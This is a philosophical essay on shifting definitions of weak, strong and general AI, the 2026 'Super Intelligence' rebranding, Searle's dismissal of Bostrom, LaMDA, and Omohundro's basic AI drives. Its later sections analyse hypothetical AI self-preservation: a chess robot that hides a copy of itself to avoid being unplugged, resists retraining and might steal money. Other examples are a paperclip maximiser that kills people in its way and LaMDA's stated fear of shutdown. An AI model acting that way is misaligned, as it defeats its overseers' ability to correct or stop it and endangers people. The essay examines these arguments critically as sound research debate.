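For many years, Encyclopaedia Britannica's article on AI, by the philosopher Jack Copeland, distinguished these ideas more clearly than most accounts did. Copeland described three aims of AI research. Strong AI aims to build machines that think. Applied AI aims to produce commercially useful systems, such as programs for medical diagnosis. Cognitive simulation uses computers to test theories about the human mind, such as how people recognise faces. Searle's weak AI matches Copeland's cognitive simulation, but the programs people now call weak AI belong under his applied AI.

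Even Copeland's article shifted from whether a machine has a mind to how broad its abilities are. It described the ultimate ambition of strong AI as a machine whose overall intellectual ability is indistinguishable from a human being's. Such a machine might meet Kurzweil's definition of strong AI but not Searle's. Later versions of the article treat AGI and strong AI as the same thing.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published a definition of AI in April 2019. One of its headings put "weak" in brackets after "narrow" and "strong" in brackets after "general". The group explained that a general system could perform most activities that humans can, and a narrow system only one or a few. It treated "weak" and "strong" as terms from the early days of AI for the same contrast. This history is inaccurate, because Searle introduced his pair in 1980, 24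 years after the Dartmouth College workshop that researchers usually treat as the start of the field, and his distinction was not about how many tasks a system can perform.

The group also listed abilities that engineers still had to create to reach general AI, including common-sense reasoning, self-awareness, and the ability of a machine to define its own purpose. Common sense plausibly matters for breadth, but it is much less obvious why a machine would need self-awareness or a purpose of its own to perform most human activities. The group's main definition describes every AI system as deciding on the best action to achieve a complex goal it is given. By that standard, narrow systems also pursue goals, and general systems would differ by choosing their own.

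IBM's introductory page on AI gives "narrow AI" as another name for weak AI, and comments that "narrow" might be the better word because this kind of AI is "anything but weak". This is Goertzel's point about Deep Blue, that "weak" sounds like a judgement of capability although the systems are highly capable. IBM then divides strong AI into AGI and artificial superintelligence, and describes AGI as a theoretical machine with intelligence equal to a human's, which would be self-aware and conscious and could solve problems, learn and plan for the future. Someone who learned the terms from this page would think that a conscious machine and a machine that can do many kinds of work are the same thing.

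Wikipedia is useful evidence of usage because its editors try to record how other people use a term. Versions of its article on weak AI from the early 2020s defined the term both as AI that implements a limited part of the mind and as AI "focused on one narrow task". They listed AGI, superintelligence and artificial consciousness as different meanings of strong AI, and attributed the last to Searle. The article on AGI warned that some academic writers use "weak AI" for any program without consciousness or a mind. These notes are accurate, but most writers do not indicate which sense they mean, so readers have to choose one each time a term appears.

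### A system that is weak and strong at once

The definitions conflict over systems that have breadth or a mind but not both. Two hypothetical examples are a robot that can do any job a person can do but understands and feels nothing, and a program that has experiences but can only play chess, which it does like a grandmaster.

| Source of the definition | Robot that can do any job, without a mind | Chess program with experiences |
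|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig (2003) | Weak | Strong |
| Kurzweil | Strong | Narrow |
| EU expert group (2019) | General, or strong | Narrow, or weak |
| IBM | Neither | Weak |

Strictly, Russell and Norvig's terms name hypotheses about machines, and the entries show which label someone would give to a machine that confirms only the weak hypothesis or both. The robot fits their weak AI exactly, because it acts as if it were intelligent but does not really think. On the expert group's reading it is strong AI. It fits no category on IBM's page, because it does too many things for weak AI and lacks the consciousness that IBM requires of AGI. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the robot and still disagree about whether to call it weak or strong.

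For a long time the conflict made little practical difference. Deep Blue did one thing and hardly anyone thought it had a mind, so it was weak AI on every definition, as was Schank's restaurant program. The statement "all existing AI is weak AI" was therefore safe in 2005 in either sense. Language models changed this, because they can do many kinds of task while researchers still disagree about whether they understand or experience anything. The statement is now doubtful if "weak" means narrow and disputed if it means lacking a mind, so it is unclear without a definition.

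### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". "Most economically valuable work" measures breadth, "outperform" sets a level of capability, and "highly autonomous" adds a condition about how the system operates, as Goertzel and Pennachin had done with "autonomous self-control". The Charter does not address whether such systems have minds.

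| Definition of AGI | Mind | Breadth | Acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | Consciousness not needed | Nearly any operation that needs human intelligence | Not mentioned |
| Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) | "Self-understanding" | A variety of complex problems, including new ones | "Autonomous self-control" |
| EU expert group (2019) | Self-awareness, as something still missing | Most activities that humans can perform | Defining its own purpose, as something still missing |
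| IBM | Consciousness and self-awareness | Intelligence equal to a human's | Planning for the future |
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Not mentioned | Most economically valuable work | "Highly autonomous" |

The Charter does not specify whether "autonomous" describes what a system can do or how people run it. A future model might outperform people at most work and, like Claude Code, let its users choose whether to approve each action. If autonomy depended on how people run it, the model would be AGI for a customer who turned approval off and would stop being AGI when the customer turned approval back on. That would be odd, so it seems better to read the Charter as requiring that a system *could* do the work without supervision. A system that meets the definition might then still wait for permission at every step.

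Measuring breadth by economic value also means that a system's measured breadth can fall when prices change, even if its abilities don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy pays 60 billion dollars a year for desk work and 40 billion for manual work, and that a company builds a system that outperforms people at all desk work and no manual work. The system covers 60 per cent of the value, which is "most". Competition among its users then cuts the price of desk work by three quarters. People buy the same amount of desk work, but now pay 15 billion out of a total of 55 billion, or about 27 per cent. At the new prices, the system no longer outperforms people at most economically valuable work. To avoid this, one has to fix the prices at some date, such as the year before the system appeared, but the Charter names no date.

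### An order to call all AI "Super Intelligence"

"Superintelligence" usually means something more than AGI. A typical definition, from Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, is intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The term covers both breadth and capability, and people generally use it for something that does not yet exist.

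On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), that applies the term "Super Intelligence" to all AI. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the signing followed a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord. Agencies must use the new term or "SI" in official letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), which tracks the change, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms wherever the order applies.

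As the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order applies only to future documents and as far as the law permits, so existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. It defines "Super Intelligence" using an existing statute's definition of "artificial intelligence", which covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that affect real or virtual environments. Trump had used the same clause to define "artificial intelligence" in an order of January 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), so the two orders give different names to the same class of systems.

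The class is very wide because the statute sets no minimum for breadth or capability and does not mention minds. It includes programs that predict tomorrow's electricity demand and programs that recommend films. It covers systems that make recommendations as well as systems that make decisions, so it includes both Karnofsky's tools and his agents. All of these systems are now called Super Intelligence in federal documents.

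The White House's reasons for the new name fit far fewer systems than the name covers. In a passage that Giella quotes, the order says that "today's frontier systems" do more than imitate or automate "discrete aspects of human intelligence". That may well be true of the most advanced models. But the new name also covers a film recommender, which automates one discrete aspect of what people do, and the passage contrasts that kind of automation with Super Intelligence.

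Trump had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The White House similarly said in a fact sheet that the old name implies that the systems merely copy human thinking. John McCarthy chose that name in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. "Artificial" is ambiguous, because artificial light is real light but artificial flowers are not real flowers. Whether artificial intelligence is more like the light or the flowers is close to the question that divided Searle from supporters of strong AI, and replacing the word does not answer it. "Super" describes how well a system performs, so a machine could deserve the word even if Searle was right that it understood nothing.

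Trump also asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". According to Stanciuc, more than 50,000 people voted and 65 per cent preferred "super". Both terms imply high capability, so neither would have suited a class of systems that includes film recommenders.

### A ban on superintelligence in the same month

Six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, as reported in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Federal agencies now use the word in a sense that covers spam filters, but the bill has its own definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or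 that people could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

A system that only matches people across a broad range of tasks would be AGI by most definitions, but would fall well short of surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field. The bill therefore bans much of what other writers call AGI under the name of superintelligence. A system could meet the provision on disempowerment without great breadth if it had the right dangerous abilities. That provision covers what a system is able to plan and do, whether or not it would ever pursue disempowerment. The clause about easy modification addresses a problem Tallinn raised about tools, that someone else may need only a small change to make a safe system dangerous.

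### The missing definition and the agencies' usage

Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. Wiley expected the proposal to affect several laws that use the older term, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the CHIPS and Science Act. Kratsios had to send his draft to the president but did not have to publish it, and no new definition appears to have become public. On 6 December, Giella still used the statute's definition of AI to explain Super Intelligence.

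A new definition would have to resolve the mismatch between the name Super Intelligence and the systems it covers. If Kratsios limits the term to the most advanced models, agencies will need another word for everything else, and they are no longer allowed to use the obvious one, "artificial intelligence". Film recommenders will legally count as Super Intelligence if he keeps the present scope.

Agencies adopted the term unevenly. Inside the Suits recorded that on 2 October the government's website AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site was titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI". The White House menu by then offered "Lead the World in SI" but still contained a link labelled "AI.Gov". The White House fact sheet even referred to the previous administration's "SI policies". According to Wiley, the National Institute of Standards and Technology,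 which writes voluntary technical standards, announced that it was working to update its communications.

In December Giella found that officials were mostly complying, although several departments used both terms. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, its main effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times on the same page. The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their names, including a "Multi-agent AI Expert" for reasoning about what lies underground. Such a project could be excellent without being close to superintelligence in the usual sense.

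Other parts of government have refused the change. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep the term "artificial intelligence" despite "any rebranded or different terminology" in Washington. Wiley warned that federal wording might drift away from state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules, so a state regulator could soon call a product AI while a federal one calls it SI. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model at or near superintelligence. In that case, a federal agency and a congressional committee could use "SI" to mean different things.

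## Arguments from mind to danger and from ability to mind

People confuse the properties of AI systems in arguments as well as in definitions. In 2014 Searle himself argued that because computers have no minds, we need not fear that they will turn on us. Others have inferred that a machine has a mind from how well it performs.

### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a machine far more capable than people might destroy humanity while pursuing some other goal. In his favourite example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone because people would get in its way. Searle reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know". He argued that the prospect of such machines killing us "all by themselves" is "not a real danger". One can set out his argument in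 five steps:

1. A computer only goes through changes in its electrical state, which people interpret as computation. It is not conscious.
2. Nothing has real beliefs, desires or motives unless it is conscious.
3. So a superintelligent computer would have no real beliefs, desires or motives.
4. So it could not set out on its own to destroy us. *(Here "no mind" becomes "no goal pursuit".)*
5. So we have no reason to fear that it will. *(Here "no goal pursuit" becomes "no danger".)*

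Searle supported step 1 with a point about computation. As Preston explains, Searle held that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 0 or a 1, and that it counts as either only because somebody treats it that way. In the review he said that a person who adds 2 and 2 really computes, while a pocket calculator does so only in the eyes of its users. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017), a blog post on the review, objects that this looks like a quibble about words if the machine can argue the point with us. Searle's reasoning also has a gap, because even if the computation depends on an observer, the electrical activity does not, and he gave no reason why that activity could not produce consciousness.

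Suppose, though, that steps 1 to 3 are correct. Whether the rest follows depends on what it means to "set out to destroy us".

| Meaning of "set out to destroy us" | Does having no mind rule it out? | Would ruling it out remove the danger Bostrom described? |
|---|---|---|
| Form a conscious intention to destroy us | Yes | No |
| Choose and carry out actions that lead to our destruction | No | Yes |

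Searle equivocates, because he needs the conscious meaning to get from step 3 to step 4 and the other meaning to get from step 4 to step 5. He could avoid this by adding the premise that only a conscious being can choose actions because they lead to some outcome, but Deep Blue is a counterexample. It chose moves that led to a win against Kasparov, even though by Searle's account it was not conscious of them and so did not literally play chess.

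*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), an article by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), describes someone trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush people. That person would care about which outcomes the program promotes and how well it promotes them, not about whether it really plays chess. MIRI also points out that Bostrom had explicitly left consciousness open. He called his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal" on the subject and wrote in a footnote that "true intentionality" seemed irrelevant to the book, but Searle mentioned neither passage.

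Another problem with step 5 is that a machine can do harm without aiming to. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes, which cost the firm $440 million. Searle's phrase "maliciously motivated superintelligence" does not cover accidents like this.

### Intrinsic and as-if intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way beliefs and desires are *about* things, as a thirsty person's desire is about water. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle distinguished intrinsic from as-if intentionality. Someone who truthfully says "I am thirsty" has a real desire, and its intentionality is intrinsic. The intentionality is only as-if when someone says "my lawn is thirsty", meaning that the lawn behaves a little as if it wanted water. Searle thought that without this distinction everything would have a mind, because even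 water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom.

This distinction gives Searle a better argument than the one in the review. A thirsty person who finds the tap turned off will look for water elsewhere, but a thirsty lawn will not. Searle could say that Bostrom overlooks this difference when he notices that a machine behaves as if it wanted paperclips and then expects it to do whatever a creature with a real want would do, such as removing people who stand in its way. This is a fair objection to anyone who bases a prediction only on the word "wants", since a chess program behaves as if it wanted to win but will never bribe its opponent.

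However, the chess program never offers a bribe because it compares only legal chess moves, not because it lacks consciousness. If programmers let it compare a much wider range of actions, and it could estimate their effects well, it would offer a bribe whenever that scored best. MIRI describes Bostrom's imagined machine as something like Deep Blue with expertise over physical situations in general. One can therefore predict how far a machine will go to achieve a goal from the actions it considers and how well it estimates their effects, without deciding whether it really wants that goal.

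Searle could also argue that as-if goals always come from people. He accepted that a conscious person might program robots to kill everyone they recognise as human, so he could say that any danger begins with the programmer. This may be right about who is responsible, but programmers don't choose all of a machine's goals. The mathematician Olle Häggström shows this with an example from chess in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* Chess programs adjust how they score positions by playing many fast games against themselves. A program may come to favour placing both rooks on the same file in certain positions, although nobody programmed it to.

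### Replies from behaviour, competence and prediction

Häggström grants Searle that machines have no real desires. He calls what they have instead "z-desires", after philosophers' zombies, which behave like people but have no experiences. The chess program has only a z-desire to double its rooks, but it still doubles them. Häggström sees no reason why a superintelligent machine could not likewise form a z-desire to wipe out humanity. This reply works only if a machine without a mind can behave as capably as one with a mind. According to Häggström, Searle conceded this by accepting that a computer might in principle reproduce all of a brain's outward behaviour.

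Searle remarked that if the builders of an artificial brain get its inner processes wrong, its behaviour is "irrelevant". Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, thought Searle had this backwards, because the danger lies in the behaviour. The remark makes sense as advice on building something conscious, which was Searle's subject at that point, but it doesn't support his conclusion about danger. Searle also compared the brain to the heart, pointing out that a computer model of a heart, unlike an artificial heart, pumps no blood. But a computer connected to machinery does have physical effects, and one that controls the gates of a dam can flood a town.

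In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell replies by asking readers to imagine that they have analysed a program and found that it will form and carry out a plan to destroy the human race. Learning that the program will also be conscious when it runs would not change their prediction, because they based it on the code. Russell concludes that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters".

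The thought experiment depends only on the premise that a computer follows its code whether or not it feels anything, which is hard to deny. Russell also makes the stronger claim that no behaviour requires consciousness. He needs this claim to answer someone who thinks machines without consciousness will never be competent enough to be dangerous. MIRI is more cautious and allows that an AI might need something like human consciousness to plan as well as people do. Searle cannot appeal to this possibility if he accepts that a computer could match the brain's behaviour.

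Competence alone is not enough for danger either, because a highly competent program could have a harmless objective. Russell explained how the objective matters in an earlier reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that AI would be a tool and not a threat because nobody would soon be able to make it malevolent. Russell replied that if a machine's objective depends on only some of the things it controls, it will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a program divides 100 litres of water a minute between a field of tomatoes and a house, and its objective counts only the tomatoes, which grow better with every extra litre. It will send all 100 litres to the field and leave the house with none, even though nobody made it malevolent.

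The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the same position in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* It argues that whether an AI is conscious seems "somewhat academic" if the AI is covering the planet with new infrastructure and killing us as a side effect.

Chalmers (2010) had dealt with Searle's objection four years before the review. In *The Singularity*, he uses "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that it will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, because more intelligent machines are better at designing machines. He sets aside the objection that such machines might not really be intelligent by stipulating that "intelligence" in this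 argument refers only to behaviour, meaning a system's physical outputs. He writes that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

A stipulation avoids equivocation only if the word keeps the same meaning throughout. "Intelligence" does so in Chalmers's argument, because a design for a better machine is an output. But his conclusion is about capability, and a highly capable machine need not pursue goals. He allows for this by listing "disinclination" among the things that could stop intelligent systems from using their capacities. Getting from his conclusion to Bostrom's warning requires a further premise about what the machines would do.

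Dennett rejected Searle's distinction between real and as-if desires. He observed that people predict what a thing will do in three ways. They can use physics, or they can assume that it will work as its designers intended, as with an alarm clock. They can also treat it as if it had beliefs and desires and work out what it would be rational for it to do. Dennett called this third way the intentional stance. A person playing against a chess computer cannot calculate its electrical states, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen because it "wants" to win. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them.

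Dennett had an answer to cases like the running water. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but this wouldn't help us predict anything about lecterns that we couldn't predict already. The intentional stance is worth taking only where it improves our predictions. If Dennett is right about what beliefs are, step 2 of Searle's argument is false, but many philosophers reject his theory of mind. To block step 4, a critic needs only the much weaker claim that treating a machine as if it had goals predicts its behaviour well. Bostrom's warning is about behaviour, so it doesn't require the goals to be real in Searle's sense.

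After the review, the New York Review of Books printed an exchange between Searle and Luciano Floridi, whose book *The 4th Revolution* Searle had also discussed. It is mostly about whether reality consists of information, and neither of them mentions Bostrom. But one of Floridi's points bears on the argument about danger. He agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think, but wrote that they outperform people at more and more tasks while being "no cleverer than a toaster", and that the pressing problem is what our surroundings enable them to achieve. Searle did not answer this. Forumite (2022) asked in the online discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* whether Bostrom had ever replied to Searle, and nobody who responded named a reply.

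### LaMDA and "seemingly conscious AI"

The opposite argument infers a mind from what a machine can do. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, publicly claimed that the company's conversational language model LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it could feel. He had been testing whether it produced hateful or discriminatory text. A transcript he published included the model's statement that it had a deep fear of being turned off. Google replied that its staff had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence did not support them. It suspended him for breaking confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

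Lemoine told *The Washington Post* that he knew a person when he talked to one, and that it didn't matter whether the person had a brain or a billion lines of code. This amounts to the premise that whatever converses like a person is a person, which resembles Goertzel's rule for inferring a mind from behaviour.

The premise works well for human beings, who have feelings before they can talk about them. A child cries in pain long before it learns the word "pain". A language model learns the words from text by people who had the feelings, and would learn to write about the fear of death whether or not it felt any fear. Closer To Truth quotes the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who expects people to have a "gut feeling" that a robot is conscious if it can talk about its own awareness. People would have that feeling even if the robot were not conscious.

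LaMDA's answers also depended on the questions. When Lemoine asked whether it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, it agreed. When the *Post*'s reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered that it was a dialogue agent. Lemoine said the reporter had never treated it like a person, so it had behaved like the robot she wanted. But if the model adapts to its questioner, it may also have presented itself as a person to Lemoine because he wanted it to.

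Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, accepted that machines would soon behave like conscious beings but drew the opposite conclusion from Lemoine's. In an August 2025 essay he called such machines "seemingly conscious AI" and predicted that developers could build them within two or three years. He listed the abilities that would make a system seem conscious, including fluent language, an empathetic personality, memory, claims to have experiences, planning and autonomy. Planning and autonomy are closer to pursuing goals than to having a mind, but Suleyman expected people to take the combination as a sign of consciousness. He feared they would then campaign for AI rights, and urged companies to build AI for people and not "to be a person".

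Even if performance does not guarantee a mind, these machines may still have one. Suleyman gave a reason to think they do not when he told CNBC in November 2025 that only biological beings can be conscious. Searle held a similar view but did not rule out consciousness in other materials. A company that follows Suleyman's advice and trains a model never to claim feelings also removes whatever evidence those claims might have provided, which would matter if he is wrong.

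### Functionalism

Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mental state is the job it does. On this view, a state is a pain because injury causes it and because it causes distress and efforts to escape, whatever it consists of. Similarly, a device is a mousetrap because it catches mice, whether it is wood or plastic. A functionalist can argue as follows:

1. This machine has an internal state that does the job of a desire.
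2. Any state that does the job of a desire is a desire.
3. So this machine has a desire.

A functionalist who argues this way does not equivocate, because "desire" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3. Searle would reject step 2, because he thought such a state might be only an as-if desire. So he and the functionalist disagree about a premise, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

Functionalism does not justify Lemoine's rule, however, because it concerns a system's internal organisation as well as its outward behaviour. Block's machine that looks up stored replies converses like a person, but has no internal states that do the jobs of beliefs and desires. A functionalist argument from performance to mind therefore also needs evidence that the right organisation produces the performance. Later in his paper on the singularity, Chalmers similarly argues that a system that duplicated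 our internal computational structure as well as our outputs would also duplicate consciousness and understanding.

Functionalism is also easier to accept for some mental states than for others. One contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) thought that awareness of the world, a sense of purpose and an integrated mind might occur together even in an AI, but saw no obvious reason why human-level intelligence should require the capacity for suffering and joy.

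The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that a machine might have welfare even without that capacity. They consider language agents, programs that combine a language model with a stored record of observations and plans. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues placed 25 such agents in a simulated town and gave one of them the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agents spread the invitation, and five turned up at the right time. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, several leading theories of mind imply that some language agents have beliefs and desires. If, as one theory holds, a life goes well to the extent that its owner's desires are satisfied, such agents could then do well or badly. The two philosophers claim only that there is a significant probability that some AI systems have wellbeing or soon will.

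This argument could equivocate on "desire". In a theory of mind, the word might mean any state that steers action towards a result, while in a theory of welfare it might mean a want whose frustration its owner can feel. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini address the problem by arguing that a being can have wellbeing without consciousness. Their supporters can point out that many people think a man's life goes worse if his business partner secretly cheats him for years, even if he never finds out. Critics can reply that the man is at least capable of feeling the loss, while a language agent may not be.

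Someone who is unsure of each premise can still estimate how likely the conclusion is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50 per cent chance that functionalism is true of desires, a 40 per cent chance that, if it is, a particular agent has the right organisation to have them, and a 30 per cent chance that, if the agent does have desires, unfelt desires count towards wellbeing. The chance that the agent has wellbeing for these reasons is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. Whether that justifies a precaution depends on how burdensome the precaution is. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models have welfare, and this does not affect most users. Searle would have put the chance that functionalism is true of desires at about zero, so discoveries about how language agents work would have made little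 difference to his estimate.

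## Arguments from narrow to tool and from general to agent

Searle argued that a machine has no goals because it has no mind. Writers on AI similarly draw conclusions about a system's goals from the breadth of its abilities when they assume that a narrow system is a tool and that a general one will be an agent. Both assumptions appear in Karnofsky's dispute with the Singularity Institute. He thought that the narrow software of 2012 was mostly tools, and he expected AGI to be similar. The institute's writers mostly assumed that an AGI would be an agent.

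### Karnofsky's inference from existing software

Besides Google Maps, Karnofsky mentioned Google Search, Watson, the phone assistant Siri and the chess program Rybka. He wrote that every application he knew of seemed to work in essentially the same way, by producing information for a person to use. Software kept working this way even as it overtook people in one field after another. He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work".

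This argument generalises from existing programs to a future one. It rests on the claims that existing software can run as a tool and that it usually does. The second claim is doubtful. Kurzweil's 2002 list of narrow AI already included programs that guide cruise missiles. An autopilot moves an aeroplane's controls itself, and trading programs buy and sell shares without anyone approving each order. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, uses Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, as his example of an autonomous system. It estimates where each incoming rocket will land, so that it doesn't waste interceptors on those heading for open ground. Even Siri could set an alarm when asked. Karnofsky mostly listed programs that members of the public open to find something out, whereas programs that act tend to run where the public doesn't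 see them, in cockpits and stock exchanges.

His claim about what software can do is much stronger. Many airliners have a flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer to stay on the planned path. The autopilot follows the same guidance but does the steering. These are Karnofsky's two instruction sets, in a system that long predates his post. But the tool version is sometimes less useful. In thick fog, airlines rely on automatic landing because pilots can't see the runway in time to land by hand. If a person had to approve each order from a fast trading program, the price would have changed by the time they approved it. So whether people run a narrow program as a tool depends largely on how quickly the task requires a response.

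The induction also has to carry over from narrow programs to general ones, and breadth might make a difference. A route planner finishes its job with one report. A general system will also get long tasks, such as finding and fixing a fault in a company's software, where it must see the result of one step before choosing the next. As a tool, it would have to report each step and wait for a person to carry it out and enter the result. Suppose the job takes 2,000 steps, and each step takes the program two seconds and a person one minute. The program alone would finish in about 67 minutes, but the person's part would add more than 33 hours. Google Maps is therefore decent evidence that a general system could run as a tool, but weak evidence that its owners would choose to run it that way.

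Karnofsky acknowledged that some ways of building AGI, such as copying and enhancing a human brain without understanding how it works, might rule out a tool mode. Language models are an intermediate case. Google Maps's programmers wrote a step that lists possible routes and scores them, but a language model has no such programmer-written step to separate out. The software around the model can still hold back its actions until a person agrees, as Claude Code does by default. Karnofsky was right that such a switch is possible, but he also expected a tool to give people a transparent view of its reasoning, which the switch does not provide.

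### A machine that only answers questions

Karnofsky complained that the institute assumed, without argument, that AGI would be an agent. One of his two examples came from a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, and Anna Salamon. They discussed building "an AI of limited cognitive ability", such as a machine that only answers questions. They added that this approach had its own dangers, and referred readers to a paper that treated such a machine as an agent in a box.

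The illustration does not fit the description. "Limited cognitive ability" refers to a machine's breadth or capability, while "only answers questions" restricts how the machine uses its abilities. A machine that could answer any question in medicine, law or engineering better than the leading experts would have enormous cognitive ability, even if it did nothing else. A robot vacuum cleaner acts all day with very little cognitive ability.

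Muehlhauser and Salamon may have meant that limiting a machine to answering questions would keep its abilities low, because a machine that cannot act will learn less. That would be a substantial premise linking the two, but the passage Karnofsky quotes does not state it. A reader could therefore easily conclude that anything that only answers questions must be limited, or that a limited machine can only answer questions.

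### Omohundro's definition of AI

Karnofsky's other example was the argument that advanced AI would develop certain drives whatever its purpose. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" would try to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve themselves. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The paper was published in 2008 in the proceedings of the first AGI conference.

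He illustrated them at the conference with a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk: The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2009), he argues that the robot will resist being turned off, because a robot that is off wins no games. Suppose it expects to win 10,000 games if it keeps running, but there is a 20 per cent chance that its owners will unplug it before it starts. If it does nothing, it can expect 0.8 × 10,000 = 8,000 wins. If it first hides a copy of itself on another computer, which takes as long as winning 50 games, it can expect 9,950. Copying itself scores higher, although nobody gave the robot a rule about being unplugged.

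*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) derives other behaviour in the same way. The chess robot would resist being changed to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. It would want money for chess books and tutors, and might rob banks to get it.

The reasoning is plausible if "AI" has the meaning Omohundro gives it. The introduction to his paper, which Karnofsky quotes, defines an artificial intelligence as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". If "AI" instead means any highly capable system, the plausibility of each step in the argument changes.

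| Line of the argument | "AI" means a system that pursues goals by acting | "AI" means any highly capable system |
|---|---|---|
| An AI has goals and acts to achieve them | True by definition | A claim that needs evidence |
| Most goals are easier to achieve for a system that stays on, keeps its goal and gains resources | Plausible | Irrelevant to a system without goals |
| So a sufficiently powerful AI will tend to seek these things | Follows, given some assumptions about its goals and options | Does not follow |
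| So advanced AIs of any design will have these drives | Follows, if "design" means how engineers build the agent | Does not follow |

Omohundro used "any design" in the talk to refer to neural networks, theorem provers, genetic algorithms and other methods of construction. A neural network that pursues a goal and one that sorts photographs have the same kind of design in this sense, but only the first meets his definition. A chess program that scores moves in the current game and displays the best one would not develop the drives either, however good it became, because being unplugged is not among the outcomes it scores.

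Karnofsky was therefore right that the premise he disputed was part of the definition. Omohundro's conclusion also requires more than a system that pursues a goal. Deep Blue pursued a goal too, but it compared only legal chess moves, so it could not hide a copy of itself. The robot in the talk has a narrow goal, but it is a general system that can break into computers, deceive its owners and steal money. Its danger comes as much from these broad abilities as from its goal.

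*AI prediction case study 5*, by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that Omohundro gave strong evidence that an AI of a generic design *could* develop the drives, but that the claim that it very likely *would* depended on hidden assumptions. They tested the claim against humans, many of whom avoid high-powered careers or give up some mental sharpness for pleasure. A commenter replied that trading a means for an end is no counterexample, since people who spend their savings on a trip to Tahiti may still have earned the money as a means to such ends.

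The assumption about rationality is more doubtful. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would come to act like the ideal agents of economics, which assign a number to every outcome and choose the action with the best expected result, because anything else wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would keep paying to move, and at 50 dollars a trip would be back where they started after spending 150 dollars. Armstrong and his co-authors answered that people have inconsistent preferences but rarely lose money this way repeatedly, so the pressure to remove every inconsistency may be weak. A system that was not yet a maximiser might even avoid becoming one, since a maximiser sacrifices whatever its formula for scoring outcomes leaves out. They still considered the thesis useful as a simplified model, like the supply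 and demand curves economists use even though real buyers are more complicated.

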